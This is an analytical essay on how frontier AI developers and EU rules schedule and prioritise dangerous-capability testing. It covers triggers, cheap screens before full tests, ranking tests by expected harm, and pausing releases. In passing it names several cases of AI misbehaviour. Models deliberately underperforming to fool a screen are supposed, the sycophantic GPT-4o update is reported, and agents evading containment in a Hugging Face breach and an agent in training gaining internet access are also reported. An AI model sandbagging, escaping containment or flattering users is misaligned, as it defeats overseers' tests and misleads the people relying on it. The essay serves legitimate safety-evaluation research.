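OpenAI responded to the sycophantic update and to the Hugging Face breach by changing its rules on what to test and when to hold a model back. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy, and the European Union has published rules for the developers of the most advanced models. These documents are good evidence of how testers are supposed to use limited capacity, but weaker evidence of what they actually do, because most information about actual practice comes from the developers themselves.

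### What sets off a test

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary aid to complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

A company that signs the code agrees to run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. A trigger can be a period of time, an amount of training compute, a new stage of development, wider user access, or more computing power or tools for the model. The company also agrees to do a full assessment before release and another whenever it has reason to think the last one no longer holds, for example after further training, a serious incident or an advance in evaluation methods. For its most capable models, it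 must repeat the assessment at least every six months, though it can reuse parts that still apply. It may skip the repeat if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will come out within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

The code sets no numbers for the light evaluations, so two companies could both follow it and test at very different intervals. Their choice of trigger also affects what they miss. Training compute is easy to measure, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers that exempt models trained with less than a certain amount, except for specialised ones such as models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a compute trigger misses gains from better training methods, which can be large.

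Retesting after a set period covers every source of progress but can catch it late. AISI estimated, with its low token cap, that cyber time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) double every 4.7 months. Over six months, they would grow by a factor of 2.4 at that rate, or fourfold if they doubled every three months.

A leading indicator is a measurement that takes few resources and that developers track during training, such as how well the model predicts scientific text. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate, even if the score is unexpectedly low, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Leading indicators respond fastest, but a narrow new ability may hardly affect a general indicator. The Forum therefore suggests assessing new abilities such as computer use separately, even in a model that scores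 below the frontier on standard benchmarks.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic names several capability thresholds but writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. A model can cross one of them by doubling the pace of AI progress. If computing and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic would compare the new pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. No evaluator could measure such a doubling in a few weeks before a release, and Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

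OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards for further research because they did not yet meet the criteria.

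Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense for a rule that depends on test results, but it creates a sampling bias toward dangers that already have good tests. In the Hugging Face incident 15 months later, agents got around the controls meant to contain them, which involves undermining safeguards at least as much as cyber skill. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

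### Which tests come first and how long they take

The Frontier Model Forum described a sequence of tests in April 2025 in which developers first compare a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks. They can usually stop there if the new model scores consistently lower than one they have already judged safe. Otherwise, they test whether it can help with a step that experts think currently holds attackers back, such as laboratory work. Finally, they simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version with and without the model's help. These studies are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of risk, rather than for every release. In practice, developers may run several kinds of test in parallel.

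The order of testing also depends on when harm could begin. People with few resources can usually misuse a model only after its wide release, so tests for that kind of misuse can come late. A model may be dangerous during development if it can act on its own or deceive its testers, or if a sophisticated attacker would want to steal it.

OpenAI now links its tests to how a model is about to be used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which describes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

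| Source | What sets off an assessment | Order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Enough training compute, or an expected or observed jump in capability | Benchmarks, then tests of key steps, then simulated attacks | Days for benchmarks; a few days to a couple of weeks for key steps |
| European Commission | The developer's own triggers, release, a material change, or six months | Light evaluations, then a full assessment | "At least 20 business days" as an example |
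| Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports | Thresholds listed, but no detailed list of tests | Reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | The move to a new stage of use | A safety review before each move | Release waits if OpenAI needs more time |

The code requires developers to give both their own testers and outside testers enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations, along with enough computing, staff and engineering support. It mentions 20 business days twice, and neither mention sets a fixed minimum. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and evaluation methods, and 20 business days as an example of how long a public call for external evaluators could stay open. Charnock and colleagues at one point call the 20-day testing period a requirement, which overstates the text. Twenty business days is about twice the longest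 normal period that the Forum gives for tests of key steps.

The code also requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it, and with at least the tools it will have in normal use.

Outsiders can't easily check whether developers follow such rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's elicitation standard with what eight developers report doing, such as using flexible token limits in cyber tests. This can reveal gaps in what they report, but not how well they did the work. In January 2026, six months after the code came out, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators often got much less than 20 business days. The code gives that period only as an example, so a shorter one doesn't prove that anyone broke the code.

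Under the code, developers review their own compliance at least once a year. They keep detailed records for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. Voluntary rules can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Even following its rules exactly might not have helped a developer catch more dangers. To find out, someone would need to compare what its tests missed before and after the rules took effect.

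### A cheap screen before an expensive test

The Forum and the code both use light tests to decide where heavier ones are needed. To illustrate the possible savings, suppose a team has 50 risk areas to test and the model is above the danger threshold in 5 of them. A light screening test takes 1 unit of testing capacity per area. It flags 90% of the areas above the threshold and wrongly flags 20% of those below it. A full test takes 20 units per area and detects 95% of the areas above the threshold.

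1. Screening all 50 areas costs 50 units.
2. The screen flags 4.5 of the 5 dangerous areas on average, and 9 of the 45 others.
3. Full tests in these 13.5 areas cost 270 units, for a total of 320.
4. The full tests detect 95% of the 4.5 dangerous areas, or about 4.28.

| Plan | Cost | Dangerous areas found, on average | Chance of finding all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests in all 50 areas | 1,000 | 4.75 | 77% |
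| Screen first, then full tests in flagged areas | 320 | 4.28 | 46% |
| Full tests in 16 random areas | 320 | 1.52 | under 1% |

Screening first finds 90% as many dangerous areas as fully testing every area, for about a third of the cost. Spending the same money on full tests of randomly chosen areas finds far fewer. But if a single missed danger could be catastrophic, the chance of missing at least one dangerous area (last column) matters more than the average number found. That chance is 54% with screening and 23% when every area gets a full test, assuming that misses in different areas are independent.

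The cost of the plan per area is

cost of the screen + share of areas flagged × cost of a full test

which here is 1 + 0.27 × 20 = 6.4 units. Most of the money still goes to full tests, so it can pay to buy a better screen. If a screen that costs 3 units catches 98% of dangerous areas with the same rate of false alarms, the total rises to 428 units and the team finds 4.66 areas, nearly as many as with full tests everywhere. False alarms are more expensive. If the original screen wrongly flags half of the harmless areas, the total rises to 590 units and the team finds no more than before.

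### When the screen has a blind spot

The 90% catch rate could arise in either of two situations. In the first, the screen has an independent 10% chance of missing each dangerous area, so it would miss all five only once in 100,000 evaluations. In the second, a single fault makes it miss all five in one evaluation out of ten. For example, the model might detect the screen and deliberately underperform, or the scaffold might lack an important tool. The team finds 4.28 areas on average in both situations, but in the second it has a 10% chance of finding none. It would then use 180 units on full tests of nine harmless areas and get only reassuring results.

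Developers build screens from experience with older models, so the screens are likely to miss emerging capabilities. Suppose three of the five dangerous areas are familiar and the screen catches 90% of them, while the other two are new and it catches only 10%. The team then finds 2.76 areas on average. The total cost also falls from 320 to 288 units because the screen flags fewer areas, so a manager who looked only at the budget might conclude that testing had become more efficient.

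The code's rule on "similarly safe" models can let a developer skip external evaluation of a new model even if it has a new ability that the benchmarks don't cover and nobody suspects. To qualify, the model must score no higher than a reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also allow a safety margin and have no other reason to expect more danger. The reference model may not have had a full assessment either, because a model released before the code came out can serve as a reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to doubt its safety.

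Full tests in a few random areas that the screen did not flag would help reveal dangers it missed. Five such tests use 100 units and, if the screen has failed completely, have about a 48% chance of finding at least one dangerous area. They work better with a different scaffold or another group of testers. METR (2025) includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in a sample framework for developers, alongside triggers for light and full evaluations.

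Good screens for unfamiliar dangers may not exist yet. In a research agenda written with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list fast, broad pre-release screening for unknown risks as a priority. They also call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A 90% catch rate is therefore probably optimistic for emerging capabilities.

### Ranking tests by what they could change

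A team that can't test every flagged area needs a way to rank them. Safety standards usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management can help organisations decide where to put their resources. But a serious risk isn't always worth testing for. The value of a test is

expected harm if the developer decides without the test − expected harm if it decides with the test

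If the result wouldn't change the decision, the two terms are equal and the test has no value for that decision. Its value therefore comes entirely from the cases in which the decision changes:

value = q × H

where q is the chance that the result changes the decision and H is the average harm avoided when it does. With a fixed budget, the team should start with the tests that avoid the most harm per unit of cost. If a test costs c, its priority is

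q × H / c

Moving 20 units of budget from tests with a priority of 0.1 to tests with a priority of 1 raises the expected harm avoided from 2 to 20. The rule is exact if the team can divide its effort freely, and a good approximation if each test is small compared with the budget.

| Invented test | Chance that the result changes the decision | Harm avoided if it does | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
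| Help with common fraud | 20% | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Help with a pandemic pathogen | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| An ability the developer already guards against | 0% | 10,000 | 50 | 0 |

The pathogen test ranks first, although its result is 40 times less likely to change the decision than the fraud test's result. The estimates for the pathogen test are also less certain, because nobody has good data on such rare events. If the true chance or harm is ten times smaller than estimated, the two tests have equal priority, and if it is 100 times smaller, the fraud test should come first. A team should therefore try a range of estimates before it drops either test.

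The chance q depends on the developer as well as the model. If the model has a 1% chance of having the ability, the test almost always reveals it, and the developer acts on half of those findings, q is about 0.5%. A developer that agrees in advance which result will delay the release can double the test's value without running more rollouts. OpenAI's staff noticed that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, so their testing had no effect. False alarms can also change a decision, so the team should subtract the losses caused by delaying or restricting a harmless model.

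A screen changes q for each area. In the invented example, 10% of all areas are dangerous, compared with 33% of flagged areas and 1.4% of the others. A full test is therefore about 24 times as likely to find a danger in a flagged area. At equal cost, an unflagged area should still come first if the harm there would be more than 24 times as great. This is a reason to give the most severe risks a full test whatever the screen shows, especially since the screen may consistently miss some kinds of danger.

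OpenAI's criteria fit this rule fairly well. Severe and irremediable harms have a high H, because acting after release would be too late, and an implausible risk has a q close to zero. The rule can't rank a danger that nobody has thought of, so some of the budget has to go to open-ended search or random tests. A team that ranks tests only by what they would reveal about the current model can also easily undervalue harder tests, which Bova and colleagues recommend alongside those near the frontier.

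### Proposals for relieving the shortage

A guaranteed testing period would address some evaluators' complaints that they get days instead of weeks to test a model. The main drawback is delay, and a fixed period for every release would also take up scarce experts' time on minor updates. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the model, so that basic access might be enough for a small update, while a large jump in capability would justify much deeper access. A developer could set the length of the testing period in the same way. That would save evaluators' time, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before testing begins, and a developer judging alone has an interest in calling it small.

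Developers can also start testing while the model is still training. The Forum cautions that benchmarks may provide little information before fine-tuning, and that early snapshots are a poor guide to a model's final abilities. Testing more snapshots also adds to the workload. Early tests can still show when a model needs stronger containment or a closer look, even if they don't predict its final score. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so tests tied to a public release would have come too late or not at all. OpenAI now evaluates how well it can monitor a model's reasoning and actions both during training and before deployment. It also has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems to check whether the containment works.

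METR favours regular assessments of whole companies, and in May 2026 it published one that covered four developers. If a company released eight models a year, evaluating each for 20 business days would take 160 days of a team's time, while two company-wide assessments of 40 days each would take 80. The team would also know the dates in advance and could prepare new tasks. Anthropic similarly suggests that one safety analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs its own.

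The drawback of a fixed schedule is that a model may come out just after an assessment. With assessments every six months, a model released at a random time would wait three months on average for the next one. A light test at each release could prompt an earlier assessment if it showed a large jump in ability, but an ability the test missed could go undetected until the next regular assessment.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer for long periods, so they wouldn't have to negotiate and wait for access to each new model. They could also follow a model through training and read internal transcripts. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. A METR researcher did a limited version of embedded evaluation by spending several weeks at Anthropic testing its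 monitoring.

Evaluators who depend on one company for daily access may become reluctant to criticise it. They also can't test its competitors at the same time, so embedding a few experts in each company could leave no one to compare the companies. Independent funding, a right to publish and regular rotation would reduce the reluctance to criticise. So would having someone other than management choose the evaluators. Anthropic has partly done this for its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, though a reviewer who reads a finished report still sees less than an evaluator who watches the tests.

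Sharing results would avoid duplicated work. If five groups each run the hypothetical screen on all 50 areas, they use 250 units in total. If one group runs it and shares the results, the other four together save 200 units, enough for ten full tests. The code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. However, everyone may then rely on the same flawed screen, and detailed transcripts can contain dangerous information or trade secrets.

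Groups could avoid some of this by sharing conclusions while keeping their own tasks. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a confirmation takes little time and reveals few secrets, but it doesn't help METR find what both missed. Sharing failed tests and known bugs would probably help more with that than exchanging scores.

### Holding a model back until the tests are finished

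Developers can also delay a model because its tests are unfinished. In August 2026, OpenAI had not finished evaluating Astra, an upcoming model, but early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels. OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment.

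Treating an unfinished test as a warning reverses the usual burden of proof. Further tests then mainly determine whether the developer can relax its precautions, so a lack of testing capacity delays the developer instead of exposing others to risk. This gives the developer a reason to pay for more capacity. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that under a new rule for training runs, staff could not proceed until their runs met the requirements, however long that took.

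Anthropic's policy gives the best-known objection to pausing alone. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious developer may lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and makes some stricter commitments conditional on its competitors doing the same. The person who led the redesign acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy led many people to believe Anthropic would pause unilaterally under some conditions.

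The objection is strongest against a long pause in training. As the Forum describes, a developer can often delay only part of a release by restricting access to trusted users or adding precautionary safeguards while tests continue. Restricting access mainly helps against misuse by outsiders and does less to contain a model that might act against its own developer.

OpenAI has since held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its November post. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that the new requirements slow its releases. It now prepares safety cases as well, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The delay shows that a leading developer can hold back a model despite competition, though OpenAI did so after a serious incident and under public scrutiny.

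A delay gives evaluators more time to test models only if testing continues during it. After an agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Stopping evaluations was reasonable because the Hugging Face breach had happened during evaluations, but it meant that testers could not use those days to examine the models that most needed testing. A developer that expects to pause again would need a secure environment where evaluations can continue while other work stops.
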